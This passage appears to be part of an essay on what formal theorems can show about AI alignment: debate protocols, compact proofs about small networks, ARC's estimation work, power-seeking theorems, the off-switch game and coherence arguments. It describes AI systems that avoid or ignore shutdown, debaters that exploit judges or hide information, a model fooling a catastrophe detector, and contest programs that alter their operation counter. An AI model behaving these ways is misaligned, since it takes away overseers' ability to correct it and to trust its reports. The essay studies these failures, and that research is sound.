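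If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects them. A dishonest Alice still gains little on average, whether or not her argument is stable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. But the theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him with a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the correct answers at every step. The limit on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

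One reader admired the mathematics but called the paper's title misleading, and didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

The stability condition above corrects an error in the first preprint. That version used conditional probabilities, which measure how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others, and this made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later became coauthors, found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. A complete Lean proof would probably have exposed the mistake, because the theorem didn't follow from the definition.

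### The 2026 theorems

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proved a stronger result for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but she also says which are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her claim, when at most half do. Then she has misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from those she counted as support, the chance that she misrepresented it is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she had instead claimed a bare majority of 50 papers out of 99, a single misrepresented paper could decide the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules make her lose if she relies on such a narrow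 margin.

Bob has a one-in-four chance in each of three rounds, so he exposes the lie in at least 1 debate out of 64. About 190 debates then give him a 95 per cent chance of exposing it at least once, compared with 3,000 for the obfuscated argument.

The new theorem improves on the 2025 one in two other ways:

- It applies to every individual question, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds on average and allows errors on a small share of questions.
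- Bob can follow the same honest strategy against any opponent. In the 2025 theorem, his winning strategy can depend on Alice's in a complicated way.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask questions but assumes nothing about how the answers relate to each other. The number of questions must grow at least in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. To do better, researchers will have to replace the black-box assumption too.

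*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions the use of two debaters. Debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally able and that one is truthful, which may be unrealistic. The paper offers methods in which a single AI system convinces the judge. These methods work if a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result, or if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The first condition seems more plausible for human judgement, and it resembles stability.

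People found the flaws in this series of debate theorems by examining the assumptions and definitions, and fixed them by writing new theorem statements. Other alignment theorems have drawn similar objections, but no one has repaired those theorems.

### What only experiments can show

Irving worked on the 2025 theorem at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's researchers also sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) based on debate. The sketch combines theorems with experimental evidence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it still has many gaps.

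One gap is that training might not find the strategies that the theorems assume. The 2025 theorem applies when Alice and Bob both play almost as well as they can, but real training might produce much weaker play. Chen, Foster and Hazan (2023) studied this problem in theory. Many standard methods for learning to play games need too much computation when there are as many possible moves as there are things to say. The paper gives conditions under which players can still learn efficiently if they have access to an oracle that stands in for an AI system.

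*Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports an early experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker models as judges. The experiment generated several responses and kept the best, without training the debaters. Choosing from ten responses raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent on tasks such as coding, puzzles and Lean proofs. In some cases the debaters exploited the judge's weaknesses, but longer debates seemed more resistant to this. The results are encouraging, but the experiment could measure accuracy only because these tasks have answers that a program can check. People would need debate most for tasks without such answers.

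The 2023 theorem also doesn't protect against systematic errors by human judges. It allows for people who disagree at random, and more answers give a better estimate of what people think. But if most people misjudge a certain kind of study, asking more of them only confirms the mistake. The theorem counts their judgement as the truth, so an "honest" debater is one who predicts it accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether debate could still work if human judgement was wrong on some subset of questions. Three years later, protection against systematic human error was still listed as an open problem, along with stopping debaters from hiding information in their choice of subclaims.

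## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters play almost perfectly, but nobody has proved that a trained network does. Such a proof would have to be about one particular network. A trained network's weights are fixed numbers, and its developers can read all of them, so in principle a mathematician can prove things about the network just as they can about any other function.

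Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small transformers. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The theorem is a lower bound on the network's accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95 per cent of all possible inputs". In Lean, the definition of accuracy might look like this:

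```lean
def accuracy (M : (Fin 4 → Fin 64) → Fin 64) : ℚ :=
  (Finset.univ.filter fun t : Fin 4 → Fin 64 =>
    (∀ i, t i ≤ M t) ∧ ∃ i, t i = M t).card / 64 ^ 4
```

Here `M` is the network and `t` is a list of four numbers. The code computes the fraction of all lists for which the network's answer is the maximum of the four numbers.

The simplest proof is brute force, running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists and counting the correct answers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and brute force showed that their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. They used lists of four because brute force wasn't feasible for longer ones. Lists of five would need more than a billion runs, and lists of ten more than 10¹⁸.

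A compact proof replaces most of these runs with an explanation of how the network works. It consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the true accuracy. People need to write the argument only once, and can then run the program on all 151 networks. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. A program that always outputs 0 gives a very short proof, but the bound is vacuous.

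### How one compact proof works

Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each item in the input a share of influence over the output. In these networks, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its influence by about 3.4. The 13 therefore gets about 71 per cent of the attention in the list 10, 11, 12, 13, and about 93 per cent in the list 10, 10, 10, 13. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers has little effect, as does a second path through the network that bypasses attention.

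One of their strategies, the "cubic" proof, uses only part of this explanation:

1. Call a list simple if it contains only its largest number, its last number and at most one other value. The last number matters because the network produces its answer at that position.
2. To check any other list, look at the simple lists made from its numbers that keep the same largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original list. For 7, 20, 50, 31, they include 7, 7, 50, 31 and 20, 20, 50, 31. This works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 7 and 20 can't mislead the network if neither does so alone.
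3. Instead of trying every order of the numbers, assume that the order has the worst possible effect. This costs little accuracy, because the real effect is small.
4. Count the lists that pass. Their share of all lists is the guaranteed accuracy.

There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number no larger than it, and a third value smaller than the largest. The third value can appear up to three times, so the program checks at most about 265,000 cases instead of 16.8 million. It also computes parts of the network once and reuses the results.

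Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all. The table gives the results for five of them, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for related parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of the path around attention | 2 million | 0.0003% |

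Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, and they needed more of the explanation to guarantee anything useful. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. A compact proof can therefore test how well someone understands a network, as well as how well the network performs.

Even the cubic proof is a weak safety guarantee. A bound of 95.3 per cent allows about 790,000 wrong answers, and the proof doesn't identify which lists might cause them. Testing the network on 10,000 random lists would give a much closer estimate of its average accuracy. A proof would be more valuable for failures too rare to show up in tests, but only if its bound were very close to 100 per cent.

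### Why small errors add up

A compact proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose one part of a network adds *y* points to the score of the right answer and another part adds 10 − *y*, where *y* varies between 0 and 10 depending on the input. The total is always 10. But a proof that bounds each part separately must use each part's minimum, which is 0, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least 0.

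The correction in the table deals with losses like this one by moving the portion of the second part that depends on *y* into the first part, where the two can cancel. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent without noticeably more computation. But it works only when someone knows how the parts are related.

In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, or tables of weights. When they replaced the final product with a simple approximation, the error was small. When they instead approximated the individual matrices and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

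Worst-case error bounds get looser as networks get deeper. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) derives an error bound for networks with many layers. At each layer, it multiplies the bound from the previous layer by the most that the layer can magnify a difference, then adds any new error. If each layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, more than 1,000 times the error from a single layer, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

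### From toy networks to large ones

Later work has applied compact proofs to networks that learn group operations, a family of mathematical rules for combining two things into a third. One example is modular addition, or addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports that a more detailed explanation of how networks perform these operations gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. This is further evidence that better understanding leads to tighter bounds, from a second kind of task that is still very simple.

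The same paper outlines how to build a compact proof, "in principle", from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity across several layers as a combination of features. Its more practical result is a measure of how much features interfere with each other when they share a neuron, taken from one of the error terms in the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods. For now, grading explanations seems a more realistic use than certifying that an AI system is safe.

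The networks in the 2024 study had about 8,300 weights and a single layer. Current models can have trillions of weights, more than 100 million times as many. They also contain components that those networks lacked, including the layers of neurons that usually follow attention.

People devised the 102 strategies, and computers did the calculations. An AI prover could plausibly do much of the devising too. The claim that a program never overestimates accuracy is an ordinary theorem, and software can score a strategy by how much computation it needs and how tight its bound is. But if the errors in a large network cancel for no reason that can be stated briefly, any proof that they cancel will be long, and even a stronger prover won't find a short one.

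### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC, which funded the 2024 study, thinks proof is too strict a standard for explaining networks. A proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is unexplained, whereas ARC wants to treat the unexplained parts as random until there is evidence of structure. If 100 unrelated errors are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, a proof has to allow for a total as large as 100, but the typical size of the total is about 10.

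An estimate can be wrong, but it might work for events too rare to test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical "catastrophe detector", a group of AI models that labels each of another model's outputs catastrophic or not. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the structure of the networks that the conditions are independent. The probability of an alarm is then one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this probability by testing alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

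Real networks won't be this simple, so ARC has a more general target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. If you estimate a network's average output from 10,000 random inputs, the expected squared error is 1/10,000 of the output's variance. The principle is that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, an estimator can do at least as well in roughly the same computing time without random sampling.

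ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed the loophole by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so that a short explanation can't list all the answers. Comparator has the same weakness as ARC's first version when a solver can choose a definition.

A bigger gap is that the principle requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", and ARC has no formal definition of the term. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs but still estimate an average of 0 for all the other inputs, unless it had an explanation for the pattern. This example conveys the idea, but a theorem prover would need a formal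 definition. Dropping the requirement would make the principle nearly trivial, since ordinary sampling meets the other requirements.

### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's clearest success is with networks that have random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks made of successive layers of neurons. Its algorithm calculates how averages, variances and more complex correlations change from one layer to the next, without ever running the network. The paper proves that, for any fixed number of layers, this is more efficient than sampling once the layers are wide enough.

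According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm also works well at realistic widths. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, and it gave useful estimates for some events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure. But it often ran slower than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize it for real hardware.

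These networks have about 330,000 weights, yet ARC can't do the same for a trained network with 432. In a random network, a few simple statistics describe most of what happens. But training can make particular complex correlations important, and the algorithm can't identify which ones to track.

ARC's *AlgZoo* offers a collection of such trained networks as a challenge to other researchers. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC has studied three of them closely:

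| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-weight network compares the numbers by multiplying each by a coefficient, and the coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated the error rate of one in 13,000 with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

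This approach doesn't scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially as a list gets longer. For the 432-weight network, ARC instead tried to work out what each neuron does. It found that five of the 16 hidden neurons keep track of quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest if one particular number is left out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections that ARC couldn't explain. This partial explanation was enough for ARC to build a larger network by hand that scores 99 per cent, but ARC couldn't use it to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. ARC says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough. At the end of August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described such estimates as surprisingly difficult for networks of this size.

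Even random networks are hard to analyze when they are deep. The first scored round of ARC's estimation contest used networks with 32 layers. A participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, found that refined forms of sampling did best. ARC's reference method had a 46-fold gain at four layers but only 1.3-fold at 32, where it was also unstable. The leading entrants hadn't published their methods, so the survey doesn't show whether they found a better alternative to sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specified networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons for the second round, which closed to entries on 17 October.

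AI systems already do some of this work. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly because the models are getting better at problems with a clear numerical score. One participant said that Codex and Claude had done most of his team's work. ARC warned that a program could cheat by altering the tool that counts its arithmetic operations. A better score in this contest is therefore weaker evidence than a proof accepted by Lean's kernel.

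In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, separates two bets behind this research. He says the first, that every computation has a good explanation, is very likely to be true, and he includes GPT-5.6 in that. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. The difficulty with the 432-weight network doesn't refute either bet, but it suggests that the second is at least as risky as he says.

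### Robustness to small changes

Other researchers prove a property that is much easier to state. An image classifier is robust around a particular picture if small changes to the pixels, say up to 1 per cent each, never change the label it assigns. For each neuron, a verifier can calculate a range that contains every value the neuron could take under such changes. If the lowest possible score for the current label is higher than the highest possible score for any other, the label can't change. But these ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so a verifier may fail to prove that a network is robust even when it is.

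Most earlier work on verifying networks proves local properties like this one, according to Gross and colleagues. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to study explanations too. It looks for a circuit, a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour, and proves that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. In tests on vision models, these circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than circuits from standard methods. But a robustness proof covers only inputs close to the chosen ones, and it doesn't show that the original label was right, since a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is also perfectly robust.

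### What should the theorem say?

The theorem in the 2024 study works for any formally defined measure of performance. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, the definition took three lines of Lean. Nobody can yet write a comparable definition of "does not deceive", and researchers disagree about what deception is. ARC's estimates have the same problem, because its 2026 research agenda calls for a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, are.

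The catastrophe detector could replace this function. Because the detector is a program, "it flags fewer than one in a million of this model's outputs" is a precise claim that someone could try to prove. But ARC admits that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. If the model fooled it every time, the claim would be true even if many of the model's outputs were catastrophic.

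## What happens when an alignment theorem is correct but its assumptions are disputed?

Alex Turner spent thousands of hours proving theorems about why AI systems might seek power. He is still proud of the first paper and has no complaint about the proofs, but he now thinks he misdirected that time. He rejects the view of AI training that made the theorems seem important. Researchers have had similar arguments about a theorem on off switches and a family of theorems on rational preferences.

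### Power-seeking and the counting argument

Many alignment researchers expect an AI system with almost any goal to find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Sceptics reply that this projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using mathematics without reference to instincts.

The argument works by counting reward functions. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to one final outcome and the second leads to a choice of three. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best outcome is behind the second door. So if the first door is shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for three-quarters of these reward functions. With 999 outcomes behind the second door, the share would be 99.9 per cent.

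The general theorem covers any reward function, along with every way of reassigning its rewards among the possible states of the world. A result holds for "most" reward functions if it is true for at least as many of these reassignments as it is false for. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions in this sense, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward won't settle in any one state if it could settle in others. Shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave, so the agent tends to avoid it. An agent playing Pac-Man also tends to avoid dying, because death leads to a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes.

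They also define the POWER of a state, which is roughly the best long-run reward the agent could get from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If the reward of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that leads to one outcome has a POWER of 1/2, a state that leads to two has 2/3, and a state that leads to three has 3/4.

Turner and colleagues' results assume that the agent behaves optimally for its reward function and that every reassignment of the rewards counts equally. They acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some reassignments are more likely than others. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

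### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks the theorem is too far from the conclusion people want to draw from it. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To support fears of catastrophe, someone has to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept disempowering humanity to get it. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

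One of Thorstad's objections is about how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In the example with two doors, putting nine Dreamland states behind the first door would make 12 outcomes, and one of the nine would rank best in three-quarters of the reward orders. The theorem would then imply that most agents choose to be harmless.

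Thorstad sees two ways to respond. If the prediction is right, designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, the number of outcomes behind a door is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

One reader of the theorems raised a related problem. A modeller can add a log of the agent's past actions to the description of each state without changing anything about the world. But this can turn the model into a tree in which every state has equally many branches, so that every state has the same POWER when rewards are random. These seem to me the most damaging objections to using the theorem to make forecasts, because they show that its predictions depend on how the modeller chooses to describe the states.

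An agent acts on the rewards it has, so even an agreed way of counting the possible reassignments of those rewards would not show what it will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, no matter how many agents with reassigned rewards would refuse. The count matters only if training might easily have produced one of those agents instead, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. He also notes that language models use a good deal of moral common sense to interpret badly stated goals. When he told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it still refused to give everyone tumours for research. That is weak evidence, since a model's description of what it would do may not match what it does.

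In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random. He finds that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their current desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

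Turner's own criticism, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that people wrongly expect very capable trained systems to pursue reward. In the kind of reinforcement learning he discusses, reward changes the network during training, but the finished network may pursue something else, or nothing that resembles a single goal. If so, a theorem about which actions maximize reward doesn't directly predict what the network will do. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) blames the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers for the hours he spent on power-seeking theorems.

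### Retargetable and trained agents

Before he turned against this line of work, Turner removed the assumption of optimality. His sequel with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, assumes only that the decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, an agent that always seeks the *worst* outcome also chooses the second door in 18 of the 24 orders. The result covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome, and even quantilizers if their base distribution treats all plans as equally likely, but not an agent that chooses the first door whatever its goal is.

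This answers the objection that real systems aren't optimal, but it still counts goals equally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) narrows the count to the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assumes that the agent learns one of these goals. The paper proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

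Suppose that training settles how the agent values everything it has encountered, but that the four outcomes behind the two doors are new. Every ranking of the four is then compatible with training, and the agent again prefers the second door in three-quarters of them. This argument is better than counting all conceivable goals, but it still assumes that training leaves the agent's attitude to shutdown open. If developers train a system to shut down on request and this training carries over to new situations, the rankings are no longer equally likely. Researchers would need experiments to find out how well such training carries over.

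*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that this claim may not help much in predicting how future systems will behave. It predicts their behavior more reliably if they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because total control would help with almost any goal, whereas a little extra power may not be worth what an agent must give up to get it.

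A proof checker such as Lean would accept a correct proof about optimal agents without any evidence that optimal agents exist. It would also have accepted an early result that Turner later played down. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he explained that one link he had proved between the two was "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

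A prover could have helped with the slogan that agents seek power, however. A precise version might be "the action that leads to more POWER is at least as likely to be optimal". Turner and colleagues show that this is false. In their counterexample, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. For most reward functions, going to the more powerful state is a detour. Software can easily check a small counterexample like this, and a capable prover could probably find one.

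### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about goals might make an agent cautious, even if it can't make the agent's designers feel safe. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants, but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

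Suppose the plan is worth either +2 or −1 to the person, with equal probability, and that being switched off is worth 0:

- Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, because a person who never makes mistakes allows the good plan and stops the bad one.

The robot therefore gains 0.5 by leaving the switch alone. The theorem is that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad. The robot doesn't have to be programmed to obey, because the person's decision gives it a reason to defer by providing information about whether the plan is good.

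The result depends heavily on the assumption that the person is rational. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.5 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × *e*, or 1 − 1.5*e*. This is more than the 0.5 from ignoring the switch only if *e* is below 1/3. A robot that expects mistakes 40 per cent of the time gets 0.4 by deferring, so it does better to ignore the switch.

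The limit becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident in its plan:

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Robot defers only if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 1.7 | 5.3% of the time |
| 99% | 1.97 | 0.5% of the time |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this problem and think ignoring the person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also prove that a robot with no uncertainty left will defer only to someone who never errs. Designers could keep the robot unsure on purpose, but that would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

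The original calculations for the off-switch game with people who make mistakes assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. That choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who can't observe everything.

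### A robot with a sign error

These extensions leave a deeper assumption in place, which is that the robot's uncertainty is about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it isn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the more general theory behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. The robot doesn't know θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This gives either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so the robot chooses the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ.

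The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time. The robot then takes the risky action and ignores the order to shut down, for a payoff of −50. This contributes −2.5 to the average result, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy the person could follow makes the robot worth having. The robot is uncertain about θ, in line with the theorem, but it assigns no probability to a sign error.

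Carey tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys. This is worth 1 when the program is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can press the button, if there is one. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut down, so it does no useful work. Compensating the robot for exactly what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit.

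Defenders of the theorem can reply that it never covered a robot with a sign error, because it requires the robot to have correct beliefs given the evidence. Carey agrees. The robot could in principle be uncertain about its own programming too, but Carey argues that it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that nobody can carry out the resulting calculation exactly. Any approximation would itself have to be free of serious errors.

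Smitha Milli and several creators of the off-switch game proposed a partial solution. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts those orders. If the model fails this check, the robot obeys permanently. Carey responded with the example of a robot that can't tell two actions apart. The person always orders the better one, and the robot records that its prediction was right. After the trial, the robot always performs the worse one, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

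Later mathematics supports Carey's general worry. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies systems that infer what people want from how they behave. If such a system assumes that people always act optimally, its conclusions are not robust to any error in that assumption. Models that allow for some randomness in human behaviour tolerate several kinds of error, but in general this kind of inference can be highly sensitive to a wrong model of people. These results are useful in a dispute about assumptions because they replace the general objection that a model might be wrong with theorems about which errors matter.

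Lean would have correctly accepted the original theorem, because its hypotheses include both that the person is rational and that the robot's beliefs are correct. A prover could have produced Carey's counterexample only if someone had asked it what happens when the robot's beliefs can be wrong. A formal statement makes such questions easier to spot because it lists each hypothesis separately, but someone still has to recognize which hypothesis to question.

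Carey's own proposal is a shutdown module small and simple enough to verify rigorously, which would work even if programmers had made large mistakes elsewhere. Under a wide range of such mistakes, the rest of the system should have no reason to damage or remove the module, and a slight reason to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. That would give provers a new theorem to work on, with weaker assumptions. Debate researchers similarly rewrote their theorem after finding obfuscated arguments.

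### Do rational agents have to maximize utility?

The robot in the off-switch game maximizes expected utility, as do the agents in many other alignment models. People often justify this assumption with coherence arguments, which aim to show that any other kind of agent would harm itself by its own standards.

The classic example is a money pump. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Starting with an apple, they pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. They now have the same fruit as before and three pence less, and a trader can repeat this until they run out of money.

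Several famous theorems seem to generalize the example. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem on expected utility, which Li formalized with a faulty continuity axiom. Another of its axioms is completeness:

```lean
def Complete {A : Type*} (pref : A → A → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b, pref a b ∨ pref b a
```

Here `pref a b` means that *a* is at least as good as *b*. Completeness requires at least one of `pref a b` and `pref b a` to hold for every pair of options. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap, and the axiom fails.

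A gap is different from indifference. Suppose someone can't rank a research job abroad against a teaching job at home. If they were indifferent, an extra £100 for the research job would make them prefer it. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests that they have a gap.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that the AI safety community has misdescribed so-called coherence theorems for about fifteen years. People often cite them as showing that an agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose strategies that are worse than others available to it. Thornley says that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, so it doesn't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences will lose anything.

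One can try to build a money pump for gaps. Someone with an offer of the research job with the £100 bonus swaps it for the teaching job, then swaps the teaching job for the research job without the bonus. Both swaps are permissible because they can't rank the teaching job against the research job, with or without the bonus, but together the swaps leave them £100 worse off.

But they can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. Having given up the research job with the bonus, they refuse the same job without it and keep the teaching job. They don't consider the teaching job worse than what they started with, so the pump fails even though their preferences are still incomplete.

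This matters for alignment because a system might have a preferential gap between shutting down now and continuing to run. Coherence arguments alone would not show that such a system must give something up to keep running, or that it must eventually become an agent that would.

### The replies to Thornley

Some readers of *There are no coherence theorems* objected to its title. One preferred a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent has some orderly property if it avoids harming itself in some particular sense. Such theorems clearly exist on that definition, though people have to judge what counts as harming oneself. A commenter also called the title plainly wrong. The commenter thought a critic would need stronger arguments against completeness and against other possible ways of showing that incoherent agents lose out, but left the details to others.

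The discussion has also produced more mathematics, including Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which LessWrong lists under *Coherence Arguments*.

A defender could also point out that someone who follows the rule looks fairly coherent from outside. They gave up the research job with the bonus for the teaching job, then refused the research job without the bonus. A complete ranking that puts the teaching job first could explain both choices. But if they had started with the teaching job, the rule would have allowed them to swap it for the research job without the bonus. No single ranking explains that swap as well as the earlier choices if more money is always better. So the rule protects people with gaps from this pump without making them utility maximizers.

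Thornley seems to be right about the strong claim, and the replies mostly defend weaker ones. The weaker claims may still be important, but they don't justify assuming that every sufficiently capable AI system will maximize expected utility.

In this case, stating the claim in a proof assistant could have exposed the problem, even without a proof. Thornley thinks that if people had tried to state the theorems precisely, they would have discovered that there were none. Anyone writing the claim in Lean would have to either include completeness as a hypothesis or leave it out. If they include it, the theorem doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences. If they leave it out, the two jobs and the £100 bonus provide a counterexample small enough for a prover to find.

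Even then, the result would depend on the definition of an agent. An agent that can remember the options it has given up can follow the rule and escape the pump. If the agent has no memory and may choose either option whenever it has a gap, it can lose the £100.

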